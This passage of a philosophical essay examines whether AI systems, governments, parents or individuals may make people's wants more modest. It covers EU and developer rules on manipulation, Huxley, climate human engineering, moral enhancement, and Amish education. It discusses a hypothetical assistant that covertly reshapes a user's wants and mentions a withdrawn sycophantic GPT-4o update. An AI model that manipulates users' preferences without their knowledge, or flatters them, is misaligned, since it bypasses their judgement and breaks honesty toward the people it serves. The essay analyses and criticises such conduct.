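Three of her examples concern people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he understands what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

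Ammann thinks the cases differ in how much each person directs the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, while Finley's has features of both. Nadia is in a somewhat worse position than Finley, who could at least see that the videos were about jazz. Nadia could have switched off the assistant at any time, but she didn't know there was anything to stop.

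Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which explicit measures narrow what people notice, to explain how an assistant could block a legitimate change. Students who focus on their grades may lose sight of curiosity or wisdom, which grades don't measure. Likewise, an assistant that chooses hobbies for George to suit a fixed list of his values may prevent him from discovering new values. This is a problem for any programme that keeps people's wants modest by keeping those wants predictable. Without such a programme, Nadia might have found something difficult and expensive that she loved more than either a house or a flat.

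Readers of Ammann's essays have raised several objections. In one, a pill pays a million dollars to whoever takes it but makes them slightly more like a murderer, and therefore more willing to take the next pill. Someone could take each pill freely and still end up with terrible values. Ammann acknowledges that self-determination isn't all that matters and calls her account provisional.

Another reader thinks some good changes must be irreversible for a while, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Such a change might be acceptable if the person would endorse it both now and after learning much more. Ammann sees the appeal of this test, but doubts that there is always a single, better-informed version of a person to consult, or that anyone could know what that version would accept.

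A third critic denies that people want their most basic values to change. On this view, what looks like a change of values is usually a change in how people pursue them. Nadia may have wanted a large house only so that friends could stay, and then found that a sofa bed would do. That would be an update in Russell's sense, and fairly harmless. But that explanation doesn't cover someone who wanted the house for its own sake, and most people can't say exactly which of their values are basic.

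Ammann accepts that her standard would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless some sophisticated process behind the button made the change legitimate for everyone involved. For the same reason, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone's wants modest.

### The rules companies already face

European Union law forbids some kinds of AI influence. The 2021 draft of the AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, covered subliminal techniques. The final version of Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if a technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

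The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, distinguish manipulation from persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They also note that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it, so the company can't escape the ban just by saying nobody planned what happened to Nadia.

The assistant's conduct may also fall outside the ban in Article 5(1)(a) because the ban requires significant harm, and Nadia is better off. Harm can be financial and can build up over time, so she might have a case if giving up on a house had cost her a great deal of money. Otherwise, the article probably permits what the assistant did, even if it wronged her. The ban also concerns decisions, so it may not apply to a want that fades before she has any decision to make.

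The leading developers' rules are stricter on this point because they apply whether or not the influence does harm. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which resembles Colburn's test.

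| What the assistant does | EU Article 5(1)(a) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a user who asks to want less, using methods it explains | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Argues openly, without being asked, that the user should want less | Permits | Forbids if this is its own agenda | Discourages |
| Makes the user's wants more modest without their noticing, and benefits them | Probably permits | Forbids | Forbids |
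| Does the same but seriously harms them | Forbids if the other conditions hold | Forbids | Forbids |

The case in which a user asks for covert methods is harder to classify. Colburn would allow it, but Anthropic's rule against bypassing rational agency might forbid it even with the user's permission. Anthropic also says people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. That standard is sensible for someone who asks for code without wanting to learn programming, but it protects Nadia less, because she would be reflecting after the assistant had changed her.

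A written rule also doesn't remove a model's incentive to break it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models not to be sycophantic in February 2025, two months before the company withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

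## Who may shape a population or the next generation

The company could have asked Nadia before its assistant changed her, but a government that tries to make a whole country's wants more modest can't get everyone's agreement. If it does this through upbringing or genes, the people it affects most don't exist yet.

### Full bellies and few desires

Chapter 3 of the *Daodejing*, the Chinese classic traditionally attributed to Laozi, advises rulers not to prize rare goods, so that people won't steal them, and not to show people things that excite their desires. In James Legge's Victorian translation, the wise ruler "empties their minds, fills their bellies, weakens their wills, and strengthens their bones".

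Legge thought this meant keeping people simple and ignorant. Others read it more kindly. Paul Carus (also on Sacred Texts) took it to mean that the ruler rids people's hearts of desires but looks after their bodily needs. In D. C. Lau's translation (reproduced in the blog post *#3 The Hidden Path to Harmony*), the ruler keeps people "innocent of knowledge", which sounds gentler than "ignorant". *Governing Through Non-Interference*, a forum post, says the ruler in the chapter creates conditions in which people can flourish, without actively intervening. Scholars also disagree about the whole book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some readers see it as mystical and others as ethical or political.

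The gentle reading suits the advice about rare goods, since a ruler who stops displaying treasure only removes a temptation. It suits the end of the chapter less well, because there the ruler makes sure that clever people don't dare to act, which a ruler who left people alone wouldn't need to do.

Otterholt, in *The Taste Approach*, offers a modern version for policy makers. If W is a person's well-being, I is their income and C is the cost of their tastes, then

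W = I / C

In the formula, halving C raises W as much as doubling I, and it uses no extra resources. Otterholt allows that a government could in principle do this by social or genetic means, but only briefly raises the question of whether anyone could trust rulers with such power. The formula gives a reason for worry. As C approaches zero, someone with almost no income scores as well as a millionaire, so a ruler who cared only about W could leave people hungry. The *Daodejing*, by contrast, advises rulers both to reduce people's desires and to feed them.

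### Contentment by design

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is the standard picture of a state that engineers contentment. The World State grows embryos in bottles, adjusts them to fit a caste, and plays slogans to children while they sleep. Adults who still feel unhappy take a drug called soma. *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice* (Zwarthoed, 2015) quotes the ruler's explanation that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

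Most of the wants that the state instils in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* aren't modest. Nurses give babies electric shocks to make them hate flowers, because loving nature doesn't keep factories busy. The state then teaches the same children to love country sports that need elaborate equipment, and to throw clothes away instead of mending them. Its planners want stability and full employment, so they engineer wants that serve those aims. Planners who could set everyone's wants would choose modest ones only if those served the planners' own aims.

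In *Brave New World*, an outsider named John, who grew up on a reservation and reads Shakespeare, claims the right to be unhappy. Hardly any citizen would join him. The ruler admits that the state gave up great art and free science for the sake of happiness, and he thinks it was right to do so. Anyone who judges a society only by how well it satisfies its members' wants will struggle to say what is wrong with this one.

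### Smaller people for a cooler planet

The closest thing to a detailed proposal for changing people instead of a technology comes from climate ethics. In *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) assume that changes in behaviour and measures such as carbon taxes won't be enough. They therefore argue that biomedical changes to people are worth considering, but not that anyone should adopt them. They think these changes may be less risky than manipulating the planet with mirrors in space.

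| Measure | How it might work | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meat intolerance | A patch that makes the immune system react to beef | What people enjoy eating |
| Smaller people | Selecting embryos, hormone treatment or lower birth weight | How much people need |
| Fewer births | Improving cognition, which may lead people to have fewer children | How many children people have |
| More altruism and empathy | Drugs such as the hormone oxytocin | What people care about |

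Making people smaller doesn't change what they want. By the paper's figures, reducing average height in the United States by 15 centimetres would reduce body mass by 23 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women, and their bodies' energy needs by 15 and 18 per cent respectively. They would eat less, but they could still want large houses just as much.

Liao and colleagues insist that these measures should be voluntary, perhaps encouraged by tax breaks or subsidised health care. The meat patch is the easiest to defend as voluntary, because it would mainly appeal to people who already wish they could give up meat. Like Russell's cake eater, they lack only the ability to act on their preference.

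They also argue that human engineering could increase liberty. If each family had a fixed allowance of greenhouse gas emissions, enough for two children, and smaller children emitted less, some families could have more than two. But the 15-centimetre reduction wouldn't be enough to allow a third child. Even if each child's emissions fell by the full 25 per cent, the allowance would cover 2/0.75, or about 2.7 children. Parents would also be gaining this choice through a change to their children's bodies.

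### Volunteers and free riders

*Ethics, Policy & Environment* published the proposal together with several replies. *Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas* argues that such a programme can't easily be voluntary, just and effective at once. Suppose a treatment burdens each person who takes it but benefits everyone if enough people take it. If enough people volunteer, everyone else gets the benefit without the burden, which is unjust. If too few volunteer, they bear the burden and nobody benefits. Compulsion would avoid both outcomes, but Liao and colleagues reject it.

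In *Human Enhancement and the Proper Response to Climate Change*, Fanciullo thinks the main obstacle is that living well and emitting a lot currently go together, so he recommends looking for enhancements that people would want for their own sake. Taking part would then benefit people, making p negative, and they could do it without caring about the climate. Modest wants might work the same way if they made people happier. But people would have to find the treatment attractive beforehand, and the most ambitious people are the least likely to want their ambitions reduced.

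Clive Hamilton, writing in The Conversation, objects that the proposal mistakes a political failure for a lack of personal willpower. He also wonders why people who won't buy a smaller car would agree to engineer their children. First Things' *Tiny, Happy People* calls the idea "both naive and hubristic" because the human body is so intricate. Hamilton's first objection also applies to AI, because a company with an unsafe system would find it convenient to blame its users for wanting too much.

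Zwarthoed, in *On the limited appeal of human engineering*, points out that the cheapest way to make people shorter is to underfeed them as children, which also harms their brains. She thinks nothing in Liao and colleagues' proposal rules this out, because its only firm premise is that climate change must be mitigated. This is a little unfair, since they suggest that parents may use a controversial treatment if it promotes the child's well-being overall, which underfeeding does not. But she is right that they need some account of what one generation owes the next, which their proposal doesn't supply.

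Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the poorest people might be unable to refuse a payment for having smaller children. They suggest withholding the payment from anyone likely to fall below a sufficient height. Paying people to want less would raise the same problem, since the offer would appeal most to the poorest people, who already consume the least.

They also warn against rejecting the idea just because it is unfamiliar and note that societies already add fluoride to drinking water. But few people can avoid tap water, so the comparison also supports measures that are hard to avoid, which is more than they ask for.

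### Moral enhancement and the freedom to fall

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu were more willing to consider compulsion. Their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* argues that doing great harm is much easier than doing great good, and that technology is giving more people the means to kill on a mass scale. Human morality evolved in small groups, so people care mostly about those close to them and respond weakly to large numbers of distant victims. Persson and Savulescu doubt that traditional moral education can correct this in time. They recommend research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. In a 2008 article they wrote that safe and effective treatments should be obligatory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer.

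Suppose that 800 people would release a deadly pathogen if they could, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year. An attack within the year is almost certain. If a treatment reforms 99 per cent of them, eight remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent. But if those eight keep trying for fifty years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98 per cent. Moral enhancement would therefore have to be nearly perfect, or delay an attack long enough for other protections to be put in place.

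John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), drawing on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what one must, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy what is valuable about doing right. He would rather improve people's reasoning, through education or cognitive enhancement, and leave them to act on it.

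Persson and Savulescu answer that stronger sympathy doesn't make anyone less free. The kindest people find cruelty almost unthinkable, yet they act for reasons and nobody considers them puppets. They also imagine a God Machine that reads everyone's thoughts and changes an intention only when someone is about to do something terrible. Persson and Savulescu accept that this removes a freedom, but they think preventing murder may be worth it.

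Harris's objection seems strong against the God Machine and weaker against a drug that makes people a little kinder. But such a drug could make a population too trusting and therefore easy to exploit. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which people who had taken oxytocin were less likely to become wary after learning that others had betrayed their trust.

None of this directly supports making wants modest. Wanting a large house isn't wrong, so the treatment would have no wickedness to cure. A fanatic who lives on very little can still release a pathogen. The argument from catastrophe supports making people less cruel and less reckless, which is compatible with expensive tastes.

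### Power over later people

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argues that humanity's power over nature is "power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". Contraception, for example, gives the living power over who will exist later. Each generation limits its predecessors' power by rebelling against what they left it. But if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even if they had impressive machines. Lewis expected a few hundred planners to end up ruling billions of people.

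He then argues that the planners would have only their impulses to guide them. They would regard conscience as something they manufacture in others, so they couldn't consistently treat their own as an authority. This argument is less convincing, because someone can know where their conscience came from and still think cruelty is wrong. The point about power doesn't depend on it, since even kind and thoughtful planners would be deciding for people who couldn't answer back.

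In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas focuses on how choosing a child's genes could change the relationship between parents and children. A daughter whose parents push her into piano lessons can argue with them, and she can quit at sixteen. If they instead choose genes that give her a love of music, she can't reject their choice in the same way. Habermas fears that she might not see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her parents' equal. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

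Many people reject Habermas's objection to parents choosing a child's genes because nobody chooses their own genes anyway, and a girl whose parents selected genes for a love of music can still become a plumber. Habermas replies that her parents intended something for her, whereas nobody intends anything when genes are inherited by chance. Her parents' intention may change how she sees herself, but whether it makes her less free depends on how strongly the genes influence her.

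Parents can't assume that a child would agree to being given modest wants, as they can with good health. Some children would grow up grateful, but others might have loved an ambitious life. As in Nadia's case, approval given only afterwards doesn't settle whether the shaping was right.

### Can the next generation undo it?

The obvious reply to Lewis and Habermas is that every generation shapes the next. This is the no-neutral-baseline argument again, and it is stronger for children than for adults. An adult already has wants that a government could leave alone, but something will shape a newborn's wants, and the only question is what. Zwarthoed adds that children learn to like the world that adults leave them. Few people today, for example, miss the dodo, which died out long before they were born.

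Lewis and Habermas both accept that upbringing is a kind of shaping. Lewis compares traditional teachers, who live by what they teach, to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and his planners to poultry-keepers. Habermas sets upbringing apart because a child can later challenge it. Both assume that the young can eventually undo some of what their elders did, which suggests reversibility as a test.

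*Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas* distinguishes three kinds of change. A permanent change, such as reduced height, can't be undone. A stable change, such as a prosthetic limb, lasts until someone removes it. An unstable change, such as the effect of a memory drug, wears off on its own. The paper says that if human engineering were ever compulsory, a reversible change would be preferable, because people could then repair any harm.

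Reversibility is a better safeguard for changes to people's bodies than for changes to their wants. A short man can resent his height even though he is stuck with it, but someone who has lost an ambition might never want to take an antidote, even if a good one were available. A change to someone's wants can therefore be permanent in practice even when it is technically reversible. Huxley's soma, for example, wears off in hours, yet people keep taking it.

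A temporary change partly avoids this problem. If a treatment that reduced ambition wore off every month, an adult's old wants would return and they could decide whether to take it again. A child treated since birth would have no old wants to return to. They could stop the treatment, but the wants that emerged would be new to them.

Whether shaping can be reversed also doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Nobody can undo having learned a first language, yet hardly anyone minds, and propaganda can be wrong even if its effects fade within a week. Reversibility matters most when the shapers may be mistaken about what is good for people, which is very likely when they are choosing wants for a world they won't live to see.

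### Leaving enough to change one's mind

A generation that is free to revise its wants also needs the resources to satisfy the new ones. Suppose the present generation needs 100 units of resources per person to be satisfied and raises its children to need only 40. If satisfaction is all that matters, it could leave them 40 each and use up the rest. The children would be as satisfied as their parents, but if any of them later wanted more, their parents would already have used it up.

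Zwarthoed calls this the fairness objection, and compares such adults to the Thénardiers in *Les Misérables*, who live comfortably while a child in their care goes without. She defends giving children wants that take few resources to satisfy, provided they also learn to question those wants. She argues that an influence a child couldn't have agreed to can still be compatible with the autonomy of the adult that child becomes, if that adult can reject its results.

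Her defence requires the older generation to leave the children more than they need to satisfy their modest wants, because the children may change their minds. In the example, that means more than 40, though probably less than they would need if they had grown up with expensive tastes. She adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that the variety of options matters more than their number. Someone choosing between a city flat and a country cottage has a more meaningful choice than someone choosing among a hundred similar houses.

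She also considers conditioning so thorough that children would sincerely endorse their modest wants for life. She replies that people differ in ways nobody can predict. Someone who has learned to feel ashamed of eating meat might develop a condition that stops them from digesting plant protein properly, and would then need to be able to change. Conditioning that protected one set of wants from doubt could also make it harder for people to question a religion or a sexual morality that was making them miserable.

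This is the most defensible version of shaping the next generation's wants, but it gives up much of the proposal's appeal. A planner can't count on modest wants that people are free to drop, and can't spend all the resources those wants would save. *Parental Education and Expensive Consumption Habits* (Zwarthoed, 2017) moves from the children's own good to fairness, arguing that parents should prevent expensive habits so that their children will be able to leave others a fair share. That reason applies to the parents' own habits too. A generation that kept its mansions while teaching its children to love small flats would be treating them as Lewis's poultry-keeper treats young birds.

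### When everyone wants the same things

A programme that made everyone's wants alike would help AI alignment more than one that made them modest, because an accurate model of one person's wants would be accurate for everyone. But uniform wants would not prevent conflict. Two people can divide a basket of fruit without arguing if one likes apples and the other pears, but they may quarrel if both want only the apples.

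A society with uniform wants would also learn less about how to live. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended "experiments of living" because people find out which lives are worthwhile partly by watching others try them. If everyone wants the same things, nobody tries the alternatives that could show those wants are mistaken. Uniformity would also make the society fragile, just as a country that grows only one kind of potato can lose its whole crop to one disease.

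But variety isn't always worth keeping. Suppose researchers found that psychopathy was mostly genetic, and that doctors could prevent it by editing an infant's genes. Perhaps 2 to 4 per cent of people are psychopaths. Some of them regard having no conscience as an advantage and might oppose the treatment, but nearly everyone else would want it. An AI system that combined everybody's wants would probably recommend the treatment. Within a few generations nobody would be left to object, and the system's job would be easier because the people whose wants it couldn't reconcile with the rest would be gone.

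Many people would still favour the treatment, because psychopaths can do terrible harm to others. The case for it has to rest on that harm, because numbers alone would justify removing any unpopular minority, which in a society of contented people might be the ambitious.

A narrower change would target the human ability to see enemies as less than human, which makes killing them easier. A country that removed this ability on its own might lose a war to one that kept it. A safer change would let people dehumanise only those who had already dehumanised others. If everyone had this version, nobody would dehumanise first, so the ability would never be used. This could prevent atrocities without changing what people want from their own lives, though it would work best if almost nobody could refuse it.

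### Small steps that everyone approves

Powerful AI could make wants much easier to change through better persuasion, drugs, genetic engineering and devices connected to the brain. People might then alter themselves a little at a time, with each generation approving of the next step, and end up with wants the first generation would have rejected entirely.

Suppose we could measure the distance between two sets of wants, and each generation accepted a change of 0.1. If the changes went in unrelated directions, the typical distance from the start after n generations would be about 0.1√n, or 1 after a hundred generations. If they all went in the same direction, the distance after a hundred generations would be 10. Pressure towards wants that are easy to satisfy would push each generation in the same direction, and every generation would be content.

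One remedy is to anchor people's wants to a fixed starting point. Suppose the anchor pulls each generation's wants a tenth of the way back towards that point, and a random change of 0.1 follows. The typical distance from the starting point then levels off at about 0.23. But one generation has to choose the starting point, and it would have power over all the later ones, which is what Lewis feared. An anchor chosen in 1800 would have kept pulling people back towards accepting slavery.

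Some people would keep only basic values fixed and let everything else change as people learn. Others expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to notice harmful changes in values and stop them. But an AI that serves the people alive at the time would have little reason to intervene, because those people would approve of the latest change.

Drift would be less worrying if separate communities changed in different directions, since one might keep what another had lost. That protection would fail if a single government, company or AI system shaped all of them.

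## Education and prudence as a route to alignment

Most of the complaints against planners, parents and companies that shape other people's wants don't apply when people change their own. Suppose Nadia, before any assistant has influenced her, notices how much of her life she spends wanting a large house. She reads Seneca, rents a single room for a month to see what it's like, argues about it with her sister, and gradually stops wanting the house. Nobody has bypassed her judgement, and she could have stopped at any point. She also knows her reasons, so she can reconsider them if her life changes.

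Prudence is a person's reasoned care for their own life as a whole, including care about what to want. People exercise it when they stay out of casinos or turn down a credit card. If prudence also makes AI safer, they have one more reason to do something they were already entitled to do. They may even owe it to each other to be prudent, because chatbots learn partly from people's ratings, and someone who rewards flattery makes the alignment problem slightly worse for everybody else. Asking that person to change their habits seems no more objectionable than asking a driver to take lessons.

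But Nadia got her ability to read Seneca and to argue with her sister from other people when she was a child, along with many of her wants. The case for changing oneself therefore depends on whether other people can educate a child without permanently deciding what that child will want.

### Training desire by habit

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people acquire a good character through practice, much as they learn a craft. They become fair by acting fairly, just as they become builders by building. Children first wait their turn because an adult insists, and many later come to prefer it.

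Aristotle distinguishes self-control from temperance. A self-controlled person wants a third slice of cake and refuses it, while a temperate person doesn't want it. Neither eats it, so an AI system that learned from their choices might draw the same conclusion about both. But changing what people want protects them better than willpower does, because if the system kept offering cake at weak moments, it would probably sell some to the self-controlled person and none to the temperate one.

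Aristotle is less hopeful than Epicurus about argument. He thinks it works only on people whose habits have prepared them for it, as a farmer prepares the soil before sowing. Good habits give people the right aims, and practical wisdom, which some translators call prudence, helps them work out how to achieve them. He thinks it is also a fault to enjoy food too little or to claim less honour than one deserves, so wanting as little as possible isn't one of the right aims.

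The *Politics* applies this to whole cities. Phaleas of Chalcedon had proposed giving all citizens the same amount of land to prevent civil conflict. Aristotle replies that people's desires need equalising more than their possessions do, and that this takes education under good laws. He adds that equal land wouldn't prevent the worst crimes, since people don't become tyrants to escape the cold. His reply is an early version of the argument that people with modest wants have less to fight over. But he would train only the better sort of people not to want more, and would prevent everyone else from getting more.

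### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Habit explains a good deal about how children come to want things, but adults sometimes set out to acquire new wants. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard explains why someone like Russell's Harriet might choose an experience that will change her preferences. For example, a student might take a course in classical music because she suspects she is missing something. She can't yet say what is good about the music, since she is taking the course to find out. But she wants more than a good grade, because she would be disappointed if she got one and still couldn't appreciate the music.

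Callard calls this student's reasons proleptic, meaning they stand in for better reasons she expects to have later. Harriet may likewise see a little of what is good about an option she now ranks below others, and suspect she ranks it lower only because she hasn't learned enough. Nadia's month in a single room would be aspiration if she thought people who own very little had found something she had missed.

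Aspiration differs from Elster's character planning, in which people choose new wants to suit what is possible. Someone who tried to love a small flat only because this would make AI safer would be planning rather than aspiring, because their reason gives them no idea of what is good about small flats. They might also find it hard to keep going without a sense of something better to look forward to.

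However, a recruit to a cult also works hard towards values she doesn't yet grasp, and trusts a guide who claims to grasp them. She may feel exactly as the music student does, so to tell the two apart we have to look at how their teachers treat them.

### Education or indoctrination?

Philosophers of education have argued since the 1960s about how indoctrination differs from teaching. Antony Flew thought the difference lay in content, and that indoctrinators teach doctrines that are false, or that nobody knows to be true, as if they were established facts. On this view, drilling children in their times tables isn't indoctrination. But a great deal of ordinary moral teaching would be, since nobody has proved, for example, that a quiet life is better than a grand one, or the reverse.

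Another way to distinguish education from indoctrination is by method, but a ban on indoctrinators' methods would rule out most early moral education. Indoctrinators use threats and endless repetition, and they hide rival views. Small children also learn nearly everything, including honesty, by repetition and reward, and Aristotle's training starts before a child can follow an argument.

R. M. Hare and Ivan Snook distinguished indoctrination from education by the teacher's aim. For Snook (1972), teachers indoctrinate if they intend their pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. Hare thought educators hope children will start thinking for themselves, while indoctrinators watch for signs of this so they can suppress it. But a sincere teacher can close a child's mind without meaning to. Software can have the same effect, as Nadia's assistant might have had.

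Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena (2009) focus instead on closed-mindedness, which leaves people unable or unwilling to take evidence against their beliefs seriously. This test applies to both sincere teachers and careless companies. But nobody can be sure for years whether teaching has made someone closed-minded, and most well-educated people are closed-minded about something. It still seems the most useful test for the shaping of wants, because it permits early training in habits as long as the adult can revise them.

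### The Amish in court

The Amish, a Christian community living apart from mainstream American society, are probably the best-known present-day example of people who teach their children modest wants. They discourage competition and worldly success, and they value farming, manual work and church life. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled on how far Amish parents could go in passing these values on to their children.

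Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy took their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation, and it would have taken the children away from home at the age when Amish children learn to enjoy physical labour. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers six to one. In the majority opinion, excerpted in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that one or two more years of school would do little to make Amish children better citizens or more self-reliant.

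Wisconsin objected that children who later left the Amish would be ill-equipped for life outside. Burger called this highly speculative, because the state had produced no specific evidence that people were leaving or that those who left became a burden on anyone. Justice Byron White, writing separately, was less sure. He pointed out that many Amish children did leave and had to make their way in the world like everyone else, as Morgan (1986) reports in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*.

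The ruling protects modest wants only when they are part of a religion. Burger remarked that Henry David Thoreau, who lived alone at Walden Pond because he rejected the values of his time, would not have qualified, since his reasons were philosophical and personal. Parents who kept their children out of high school to make the children easier for AI to satisfy would not qualify either, because their reason would not be religious.

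In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Justice William Douglas wrote a partial dissent, objecting that the majority had considered only the parents and the state. He wrote that the children's future was at stake, and that a child kept out of school might never enter the "new and amazing world of diversity." He wanted courts to ask any child mature enough to have a view. According to Foster (2009), three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed. One of them, Potter Stewart, noted that nothing in the record suggested the children's beliefs differed from their parents'.

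### A right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Douglas's concern in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A four-year-old cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose an occupation, but adults can violate them in advance by making sure the child never gets to use them. Feinberg thought education should send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible. But he found *Yoder* a close case, because two more years of ordinary schooling open few careers, and requiring them might badly damage the community.

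Teaching children modest wants need not conflict with this right. Parents who praise frugality and also send their children to a good school leave every career open, though the children may not want some of them. The Amish fathers' choice is harder to defend because they limited their children's schooling as well as their wants.

Claudia Mills (2003) replies that no upbringing can keep every future open. A child who practices the violin has less time to swim, and one who samples everything may never learn what it is like to be devoted to something. William Galston argues in *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995) that a free society should protect communities that don't prize independent choice, provided their members can leave. To be able to leave, members must know about other ways of life, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and have the skills to live differently.

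Amish upbringing looks somewhat like indoctrination by the tests of aim and method, since parents keep rival influences away so that their children will stay. It does better on openness, because the Amish baptise adults, not infants, so each young person has to decide whether to join.

On average, 85 per cent or more of Amish children join the church, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). A few members leave after baptism, and the rates vary between communities, as Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* notes. Cory Anderson, a researcher who studied data on more than 263,000 Amish people, gave a similar figure in an interview with Penn State and said that those who leave tend to stay nearby.

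So leaving is possible, but we can't tell from the figures why the rest stay. Many may have looked at the alternatives and preferred their own life. Others may stay because leaving would mean disappointing everyone they know and looking for work with an eighth-grade education. Anderson also found that only 154 outsiders had joined in the past 70 or 80 years, although the Amish don't turn people away. Having to learn an unfamiliar culture must put many off. Even so, if most people raised in a way of life choose it and almost nobody else does, adults elsewhere are unlikely to take it up for the sake of AI safety.

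Modest individual wants don't guarantee modest total demand either. There were about 421,200 Amish people in North America in June 2026, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate, it would reach about 13.5 million in a century, and they move partly to find good farmland at a reasonable price.

### Choosing technology together

The Amish also practise restraint about technology, which is closer to what AI alignment needs. According to Elizabethtown College, they reject televisions, radios and personal computers but readily buy gas grills and shop tools. They fear that cars would pull neighbours apart and that mass media would bring in foreign values, though they don't think technology is evil in itself. So they judge a machine partly by what it would lead them to want. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Emms describes starting to study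 them in 2012, when nearly everyone else in America seemed to be adopting smartphones and social media.

Some Amish people have since taken up chatbots. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) describes an Ohio farmhouse without a television, where Mary Ellen Wengerd caught her husband Daniel using a chatbot to write her a Valentine. Dupré's *Amish Romance* quotes Daniel, who is a minister, as saying, "We're not just opening the door to anything."

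*Why We Need Amistics for AI*, an essay in The New Atlantis, recommends that communities deliberately choose which technologies to adopt, as the Amish do, without recommending that they copy Amish choices. Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* calls this practice "Amistics". The essay objects that leading AI companies try to speak for the whole human race, which leaves smaller groups no room to decide for themselves.

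The Amish can be selective about technology partly because they live among less selective people, who design products the Amish use, such as gas grills. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that material non-attachment could hold back economic progress and innovation if enough people practised it.

### Can a course make teenagers want less?

Amish teaching lasts a whole childhood and is supported by a church, whereas most schools could spare only a few lessons. Materialism is how much importance people give to money, possessions, image and status compared with other aims. *Materialism and Living Well* (Kasser, 2018) reviews evidence that materialistic aims conflict with personal growth, close relationships and helping others.

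In a trial published in 2014, Kasser and his colleagues tested whether a course could make adolescents less materialistic. They recruited families near a Midwestern city, mostly through churches, and analysed results from 71 adolescents aged 10 to 17. They had randomly assigned 36 of them to attend three three-hour sessions with a parent, about a month apart. The families discussed the difference between needs and wants, kept a diary of the advertisements they saw, and made a plan for sharing, saving and spending. The other 35 had no lessons.

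The researchers measured materialism by asking the adolescents about their goals, whether they wanted a really nice house full of cool things when they grew up, and how they would divide a $100 gift. Over about a year, materialism fell slightly among those who took the course and rose slightly among the others. The last measurement came about ten months after the final session, and none of the chatbot experiments followed people's own wants for that long. Among adolescents who had started out more materialistic, self-esteem rose in those who took the course and fell in those who didn't. The course had no detectable effect on life satisfaction or anxiety.

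This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The effect on materialism was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age. They also left out 21 of the 92 adolescents who returned the first survey, including three who attended only one session, which can make a course look more effective than it was. Half the families earned over $100,000 a year, and the founder of the programme taught the sessions himself.

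In a later and even simpler experiment by Lan Nguyen Chaplin and colleagues (2019), 61 adolescents kept a daily journal for two weeks, and some had to write down what they were grateful for. This group became less materialistic and gave more than two thirds of their earnings from the study to charity, while the others gave less than half. The experiment was short, so it is unclear whether these effects lasted.

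Public appeals may reduce materialism less than teaching does. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, its government called for a return to family and community values. Kasser's team surveyed 515 Icelanders twice in 2009 and found that their average materialism rose slightly over six months, probably because the crash made people feel insecure. Those who became less materialistic reported greater well-being, but other changes in their lives could have caused both. PsyPost's *Does materialism really lead to lower life satisfaction?* (2023) describes a study that separated stable differences between people from changes over time and casts doubt on the usual view that materialism lowers life satisfaction. Teaching can probably lower material wants a little, but whether this makes people happier is less certain.

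### Nudges and boosts

A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or making them much more expensive. A company that enrols its staff in a pension unless they opt out is nudging them. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's ability to make decisions. Teaching patients to restate a 1 per cent risk as ten people in a thousand is a boost, because they can use the skill on any later diagnosis.

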